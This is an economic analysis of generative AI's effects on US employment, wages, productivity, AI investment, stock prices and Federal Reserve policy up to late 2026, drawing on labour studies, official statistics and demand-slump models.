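Studies disagree about whether pay has risen or fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) finds that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT appeared. In the ADP data, firms adjusted employment but not base pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written for the investment firm Apollo, finds that real wage growth in highly exposed occupations fell by 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable effect on jobs. It estimates the lost pay at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, which is nearly $5,000 each but about 0.2% of all American wages and salaries.

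The Apollo estimate deserves some suspicion. The largest declines are among service workers and the lowest-paid quarter, while top earners show no significant effect. Low-paid workers had received unusually large pay rises after the pandemic, so some slowdown was likely even without AI.

### Why "no significant effect" is not "no effect"

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, has tracked AI's effect on employment since 2025. Its first analysis found no "discernible disruption" in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, as TechRepublic's *Study* reported. An update on 14 October 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). These results could mean that AI has eliminated no jobs, or that the data are too noisy to show the losses.

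Meng and Chen work out how large a fall in employment could have gone undetected. They repeat a Budget Lab comparison using the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households. Between early 2022 and early 2026, employment in exposed occupations grew by 1.3% relative to other occupations, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 5.0% to a rise of 7.6%.

They then ask what the comparison would have shown if employers had turned every hour saved by AI into lost work. In national surveys, workers reported saving about 0.36 hours for each hour they spent using generative AI. Meng and Chen's figures imply that people in the exposed occupations spent about 13 percentage points more of their time using it than people elsewhere. If employers had converted all the savings into job cuts,

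relative fall in employment ≈ 0.36 × 13% ≈ 4.6%.

That falls just inside the interval, so the data are consistent both with AI having eliminated no jobs and with employers having cut one job for every job's worth of time saved. The best single estimate is still that exposed occupations lost no jobs.

The calculation assumes that time spent with AI rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure, and that an hour of AI use has the same effect on employment in every occupation. Meng and Chen also made several choices after seeing the results. In one variant, the data seemed to rule out the extreme case, but no longer did when they ran the simulation with many more draws. The result is close enough that a somewhat larger sample, or another year of growing AI use, might settle the matter.

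Danish data already set a tighter limit. The share of workers using chatbots was about 35 percentage points higher in workplaces that encouraged them, and each user saved around 3% of their time, so these workplaces saved about 1% more of their hours than others. Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates rule out a loss of young workers' jobs larger than 0.36% of the workforce. Meng and Chen calculate that employers therefore turned at most about a third of the saved time into lost jobs for young workers, assuming that older workers' employment did not change.

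### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Jack Dorsey gave AI as the reason when Block cut 4,000 jobs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts such statements. It attributed to AI about 55,000 of the roughly 1.2 million job cuts announced in the United States in 2025. American employers lay off or discharge around 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so the cuts blamed on AI came to about 0.3% of all layoffs and discharges that year.

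These counts are weak evidence because they may overstate or understate AI's effect. Investors may like to hear that software has replaced staff, so an executive who hired too many people or expects poor sales has a reason to attribute layoffs to AI. But a firm that leaves vacancies unfilled has no layoffs to announce, and the effect on young workers appears in hiring. British executives who expected AI to shrink their workforce told Yotzov and colleagues that about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people.

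### How much income workers have lost

American workers report that generative AI saves them 1.4% to 2.2% of their working hours. If employers had cut paid hours by the full 2.2% and kept the money, about 1.3% of national output would have moved from workers to owners. By Fornaro and Wolf's formula, a shift of that size would reduce output by about 3% if the central bank did nothing. These are rough upper limits for an extreme case, and the Danish results suggest that the true loss is much smaller.

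The ADP data give a lower figure. The two most exposed groups of occupations employed 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 in 2022, so a 21-percentage-point gap in growth equals about 12% of that age group's jobs. The age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so even if AI caused the whole gap, the missing jobs would be less than 1.2% of employment, and a smaller share of pay because young people earn less than average.

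So far, the losses have fallen mainly on people starting their careers. This differs from Citrini's scenario, because experienced workers in exposed occupations, who earn and spend much more than they do, have mostly kept their jobs. Clerical staff may be next, as the American finance executives expect the share of their employees in routine clerical work to fall by more than two percentage points by 2028, mostly at large firms. For 2026, they expected AI to eliminate about 500,000 jobs across the economy, with a confidence interval from 260,000 to 740,000.

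The losses could grow quickly. The share of working hours in which Americans use generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% by mid-2026, and workers' reports of saved time don't include work that firms give directly to AI agents. Employers could also shrink without mass layoffs. About 2% of American workers quit each month, so a firm that stopped replacing them would be about a fifth smaller after a year. But if most firms in an industry did this at once, workers would have fewer jobs to move to and would quit less often, so employers who still wanted to shrink that fast would have to dismiss people.

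## National statistics up to late 2026

Only national statistics cover both the firms that gain from AI and the firms that lose customers to them. In late 2026 the American figures show fast growth in output and productivity, very little hiring, and the smallest share of output going to workers since records began in 1947. Inflation is well above the Federal Reserve's 2% target, and the Fed is raising interest rates.

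### The latest figures and their revisions

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter. That is the fastest pace since the third quarter of 2020, when the economy was reopening after the first pandemic lockdowns. The table lists this with other recent figures. Its GDP estimate comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), its job figures from Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026), and its inflation rate from Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026).

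| | Latest figure | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, third quarter, annual rate | +4.9% | First estimate: +3.6% |
| Output per hour, over the year | +2.4% | First estimate: +2.1% |
| GDP, third quarter, annual rate | +4.3% | First estimate: +3.4% |
| Labour share of business output, third quarter | 52.7% | Second quarter: 52.9% |
| Jobs, November | −6,000 | Analysts expected about +90,000 |
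| Unemployment rate, November | 4.0% | October: 4.1% |
| Consumer prices, year to October | +3.8% | Fed's target: 2% |
| Fed's policy rate, from 9 December | 4–4.25% | Before: 3.75–4% |

BLS raised its productivity estimate because BEA had found more investment and consumer spending than it first reported. The estimate of hours hardly changed. Revisions can also lower the estimate. In early March, BLS put productivity growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8%. It cut the figure to 1.8% later that month, as Floor Daily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026) reported, and then to 1.6%.

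One strong quarter also accounts for much of the annual increase. If productivity rose 2.4% over the year and at an annual rate of 4.9% in the latest quarter, it grew at an average annual rate of about 1.6% in the three earlier quarters. Longer periods are more reliable. Output per hour has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between late 2007 and late 2019, and is now about 5% higher than it would have been at the earlier rate. But the average since 1947 is 2.2%, so growth has roughly returned to its long-run average after an unusually weak period.

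### Growth without more hours

Over the year to the third quarter, business output rose 2.6% and hours worked rose 0.2%, so nearly all the growth came from output per hour. Employers added 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter, and Mutikani (2026) suggests in a Reuters report that rising productivity could explain why they added so few while GDP grew so fast. Four days before that article, the November jobs report had lowered the estimates for September and October by a combined 78,000 jobs (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026).

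Slow hiring can mean that firms want fewer workers or that fewer workers are available. The labour force lost a million people in the past year, so the supply of workers has shrunk. The economist Dean Baker, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), says employers added 47,000 jobs a month in the latest three months. With almost no net immigration, he says, most estimates imply that this is enough to keep unemployment from rising. In a February speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026), the Fed governor Barr had already described both job creation and labour force growth over the previous year as near zero.

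A labour force can also shrink because people give up looking for work, and the unemployment rate doesn't count them. The American labour force is about 170 million. If the missing million were all counted as unemployed, the rate would be about 4.6% instead of 4.0%, still far below the 10.2% in Citrini's scenario.

One Wall Street economist quoted by Rainey thinks the economy is at or near full employment, with few people without work left to hire. But hourly wages rose only 3% in the year to November, less than prices, and they would likely have risen faster if employers were competing hard for scarce workers. Lower immigration probably explains most of the slow hiring, but some employers may also want fewer workers.

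### Whether AI caused the pickup

Early in 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson argued that the payoff from AI had begun, citing productivity growth of about 2.7% in 2025. Imas had seen no sign of AI in the aggregate figures when he first reviewed the evidence, but in March, after a large upward revision, he wrote that he now saw one. The official estimate for 2025 then came out lower than Brynjolfsson's figure, at 2.1% according to Floor Daily. Trading Economics' *US Labor Productivity Beats Forecasts in Q4* puts growth in 2024 at 3.0%, so productivity growth slowed in a year when AI use was spreading quickly.

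Growth in total factor productivity slowed for longer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) estimates that it grew 0.8% in 2025. Output rose 2.6%, while firms used 2.7% more capital and 1.1% more labour, adjusted for skills. FRED's data series *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* gives figures for earlier years.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
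| TFP growth | 3.9% | −1.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

TFP growth averaged 1.4% in the two years before ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022 and 1.3% in the three years after. The comparison is crude because the recovery from the pandemic distorted 2021 and 2022, but there is no sign of acceleration up to 2025. This supports the conclusion of Carollo and colleagues that AI has had little effect on aggregate productivity so far and that the pickup mostly began before generative AI spread.

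If AI were responsible for faster productivity growth, productivity should have accelerated most in the industries that can use AI most. In a July Fed staff note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) test this by sorting industries into three groups by their exposure to AI. The most exposed group consists of information, finance, and professional and business services. The least exposed includes construction, utilities, transport and hospitality. Productivity grows faster in the exposed industries, but it did so before generative AI too. Soto and colleagues say that a widening gap could be early evidence of an AI effect, but the gap has not clearly widened.

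Manufacturing has not driven the pickup. Its output per hour fell 0.1% in the year to the third quarter and has grown only 0.3% a year since late 2019. The gains must have come from other industries, mostly services, where AI might help but output is hardest to measure. Soto and colleagues note that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so falling prices can distort the figures. A bank's AI tools may also improve the work of its business customers, in which case part of the gain appears in other industries.

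Rough calculations from Korinek and colleagues' estimates suggest that AI could have added 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth since 2024, at most a quarter of the 0.8-point rise in that growth since 2019. If AI saves 2.2% of all working hours, as workers' reports suggest, and firms turned every saved hour into output, it would have added about 0.6 points a year since ChatGPT's release. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* warns against assuming, as this calculation does, that people put all the time they save to productive use.

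There are two reasons not to dismiss AI's part. First, Carollo and colleagues completed most of their analysis in June and the Soto note appeared in July, so neither covers the third-quarter surge. Second, companies that sell AI can raise average productivity before their customers do, as computer makers did in the 1990s. Carollo and colleagues find that AI developers already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. The gains from using AI may come later, as the productivity J-curve predicts.

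In February Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, called AI's effect on productivity uncertain in *The AI Moment?* (2026) and urged policymakers to look for early signs in both the data and businesses. *U.S. Productivity is Rising, but AI Doesn't Seem the Reason* (2026), a blog post, describes a report from the same bank in which the economy grew about 2.5% a year for three years while employment growth slowed to almost nothing. These figures show that productivity rose but don't identify the cause.

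### Other reasons why output per hour might rise

The simplest alternative explanation is investment. In 2025 output grew 1.5 percentage points faster than skill-adjusted labour. Additional capital accounts for a little under half of that, and TFP for the rest. Some of the capital is computing equipment for AI, so the two explanations overlap, but the growth from added capital comes from buying more machines and would stop if firms stopped adding them.

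Lower immigration can also raise productivity, at least for a while. When the workforce stops growing, each worker has more of the existing equipment. If hours are 1% lower than they would otherwise have been, and capital receives about 40% of income, output per hour is about 0.4% higher but total output is about 0.6% lower.

Changes in who works can have a similar effect. Suppose 90 workers each produce $100 of output an hour and another ten produce $50 each, for an average of $95. If four of the ten leave and nobody replaces them, the average rises to almost $97. Measured productivity has gone up about 2%, although nobody works any better and the economy produces about 2% less. A fall in the number of newly arrived immigrants, many of whom start in low-paid jobs, could raise the average in this way. So could a fall in the hiring of young people, who are usually less productive while they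 learn. Payroll records suggest that AI has caused part of the fall in hiring, so it could be raising measured productivity by keeping beginners out of work.

Strong spending probably also contributed to the third quarter's productivity growth. When sales jump, firms first meet the demand with the staff they have, and recruit later if it lasts. Output rose at an annual rate of 4.9% that quarter with no change in hours worked. If this is the whole explanation, hours should catch up over the next few quarters and productivity growth should slow.

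### AI as a source of spending

AI adds to GDP as soon as companies start building data centres, even if the computers inside never make anyone more productive. In *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, written for the St. Louis Fed, Rubinton and Patro (2026) distinguish this investment effect from productivity gains. Estimates of the investment effect vary enormously, mainly because American companies import much of the equipment. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on imported servers, investment rises by $100 million but GDP rises by only $40 million, because imports are subtracted.

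The table compares estimates of the share of American GDP growth that came from investment in AI and related technology. *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026), an analysis for the bank ING, also reports the estimate by the Harvard economist Jason Furman. Gizmodo quotes Goldman Sachs chief economist Jan Hatzius. The figures from Soto and colleagues come from Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

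| | Period | Before subtracting imports | After subtracting imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | 92% | – |
| Hatzius | 2025 | – | "basically zero" |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | 56% | 35% |
| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | 44% to 50% | 36% |

Soto and colleagues' percentages are based on a contribution of 0.73 percentage points to growth of 2.1%. Net imports of computers and parts reduced that contribution by 0.45 points, so without them it would have been about 1.2 points. The national accounts do not list AI investment separately, so economists have to approximate it. Soto and colleagues add up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, extends the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending and attributes any spending above it to AI. Both methods count some spending unrelated to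 AI.

Investment's share of growth also depends heavily on the growth rate. A boom that adds one percentage point accounts for half of growth when growth is 2% and a quarter when it is 4%. In both estimates for 2026, the share is about a third after subtracting imports, which is probably the best available figure for this year.

That third is an accounting share, so growth would not necessarily have been a third lower without AI. According to Knightley, business investment outside technology was lower than a year earlier for six quarters in a row, up to the first quarter of 2026. Data centres and power generation were the only kinds of construction still growing. In February, *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* (Edwards, 2026) reported a calculation by an analyst at Pantheon, a consultancy, that company spending on equipment would have fallen without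 AI. The analyst called the weakness "worryingly broad-based". Knightley thinks the rush into technology displaced some of the other investment. Without the AI boom, the Fed might also have kept interest rates lower, and builders and other firms might have borrowed more.

Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If AI spending goes from 2% of GDP to 3%, it adds about one point to growth that year, before subtracting imports. If it stays at 3% the next year, it adds almost nothing, although companies are still building as many data centres as before. A return to 2% would subtract a point, though foreign chip makers would bear part of the loss. The economy could therefore lose a third of its growth just because AI spending levelled off.

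### The fall in share prices

In autumn 2026 investors began to doubt whether the expansion would continue. The Nasdaq Composite, a share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November and ended the day about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*, November 2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St.). In his December press conference the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, said investors were asking whether and when revenues would justify the spending (Warsh (2026), *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*). Companies with the weakest credit were also paying noticeably more to borrow.

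Share prices affect demand because people spend more when they feel richer. Knightley estimates American households' financial assets grew by $33 trillion between ChatGPT's release and mid-2026. He assumes households spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, which comes to roughly $500 billion. That averages $144 billion a year over the period, or 0.44% of GDP.

Economists usually define the propensity to spend out of wealth as the extra spending in every year that people hold the wealth. On that definition, the gain in share prices now supports about $500 billion of spending a year, or 1.5% of GDP, though the true figure could be larger or smaller. Share prices would probably have risen somewhat without AI, so AI accounts for only part of this spending. If a quarter of the gain disappeared, annual spending would fall by about $125 billion, or 0.4% of GDP, which would slow the economy but not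 cause a slump. Doubts about AI revenues could make share prices and data-centre investment fall at the same time, which would be more dangerous.

Households' direct spending on AI is tiny by comparison. Bank records suggest that only 2% to 3% of American households pay for AI services, typically $20 to $30 a month.

### Testing the demand-slump models

In Fornaro and Wolf's model, a shift of income to owners causes a slump if the central bank leaves interest rates unchanged, and an investment boom if its policy succeeds. The next table compares the signs of each outcome with the American data.

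| | Demand slump | Boom under a successful policy | United States, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | Falls | Falls | Lowest since 1947 |
| Employment | Falls | Stays full | Little hiring, 4.0% unemployment |
| Consumption | Falls | Workers' consumption dips | Grew until September, flat in October |
| Inflation | Low | Rises early | 3.8% |
| Interest rates | Fall towards zero | Rise at first | Rising |
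| Investment | Weak | Booms | Booming in AI, weaker elsewhere |

**Labour share.** This is the clearest match, but it fits both columns. Over the year to the third quarter, labour costs per unit of output rose 1.8%, while consumer prices rose about 3.5%. If the prices of business output rose as fast as consumer prices, the labour share fell by nearly a percentage point, from about 53.6%. By Fornaro and Wolf's formula, that shift would cut output by about 2% if the Fed did nothing and nothing else changed. Output actually rose 2.6%. *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported that the labour share was already at a record low in the second quarter. The share had been falling for decades before generative AI, so AI is at most one of the causes.

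Real pay has hardly moved. Average hourly wages rose 3% in the year to November while prices rose 3.7%. Hourly compensation, a broader BLS measure that includes benefits and bonuses, rose 0.7% after inflation in the year to the third quarter. Both measures lagged far behind the 2.4% rise in output per hour, which makes this a mild case of stagnation (3).

**Employment.** In a slump, unemployment and layoffs would rise and vacancies would fall. Warsh reports that layoffs remain low and that job openings have edged up. Young graduates are the exception. Knightley reports that unemployment in July was 9.7% among graduates aged 20 to 24, compared with 2.7% among all graduates. He also reports that AI had been the most common reason employers gave for announced job cuts for five months in a row, and that it accounted for 24% of those cuts. For now, these losses are too small or too concentrated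 to show in total unemployment.

**Consumption.** Sales to American households and private investors, excluding changes in inventories, grew at an annual rate of 5.8% in the third quarter, so firms are not producing "Ghost GDP" that piles up unsold. In October, however, personal income rose 0.7% while real consumer spending was flat, and households saved 4.1% of their income, up from 3.6% in September. Underconsumption theories predict that income will grow without being spent, but one month is weak evidence, and the saving rate is still low.

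The spending may depend on relatively few households. Knightley reports that the richest fifth of households by income hold 72% of the wealth, and he thinks they are driving consumption while real disposable incomes stay flat. They spend an estimated 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, compared with 7.5 cents for everyone else, according to a 2025 Fed paper he cites. Their gains have been large enough to keep total spending up despite that low rate. Repeating the effect would take another rise in share prices, and prices have been falling.

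**Profits.** Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas proposed another sign of trouble, falling profits in industries where many firms lay people off. Across the economy, profits have risen instead. Profits per unit of output at companies outside finance rose 18.7% over the year, and total corporate profits rose by $206 billion in the third quarter. These economy-wide figures could miss an industry caught in the trap, but only a small one.

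**Inflation.** Weak spending normally holds prices down, but prices are rising fast. Warsh said that prices had risen by more than 3% in a year in 52% of the 199 categories of goods and services the Fed tracks, compared with 32% in the two decades before the pandemic. AI is adding to inflation. Carollo and colleagues find that data centres have driven up the price of memory chips and other inputs, that software prices have also risen, and that together these increases are large enough to raise headline inflation.

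Prices have also risen faster than labour costs, with the difference going largely to profits. Early inflation follows the same pattern in the boom Fornaro and Wolf describe, where pay lags behind prices and income shifts to owners. But the pattern would also appear if companies had more power to raise prices, or if import or energy costs jumped temporarily. Warsh attributes part of the inflation to shocks and to past monetary policy.

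**Investment and interest rates.** Neither investment nor interest rates resemble those of a slump. Warsh said business investment was growing "at a remarkable pace", driven mostly by technology. He also credited advances in "superintelligence" with a significant effect on the economies of the United States and its biggest trading partners. The Fed's December rate rise was its second since September, and its policymakers' median forecast for the rate at the end of 2027 is 4.6%. Warsh said other major central banks appear to be making similar judgments. Hansen's condition for stagnation, too few investment projects to absorb the country's savings, clearly does not hold at present.

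Together, the figures look much more like the boom in Fornaro and Wolf's model than the slump. They also look like an ordinary overheated economy with a shrinking workforce, and the national data so far are not enough to distinguish the two. The difference matters because in the model a lasting slump can follow the boom.

### How much room the Fed has

If that happened soon, the Fed could respond by cutting its rate, because the high rates that now hurt builders and small firms leave it room to do so. It could cut just over four percentage points before reaching zero, compared with the five and a half it cut after the dot-com crash. With inflation at 2%, a rate of zero would be low enough to avoid the lasting slump in Fornaro and Wolf's example.

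The Fed could still misjudge how much spending the economy needs. The 1966 commission's rule estimates the output growth that keeps unemployment steady by adding productivity growth to labour force growth. Productivity is now growing by 2.4% a year and the labour force is shrinking by about 0.6%, so output growth of 1.8% is enough. The median Fed forecast for 2027 is 2.5%. But if output per hour in the whole economy grew by 4% a year, output would have to grow by about 3.4%. With growth of only 2.5%, the number of workers firms need would fall almost 1 percentage point a year faster than the labour force, and unemployment would rise steadily while GDP grew at a rate most people would call healthy.
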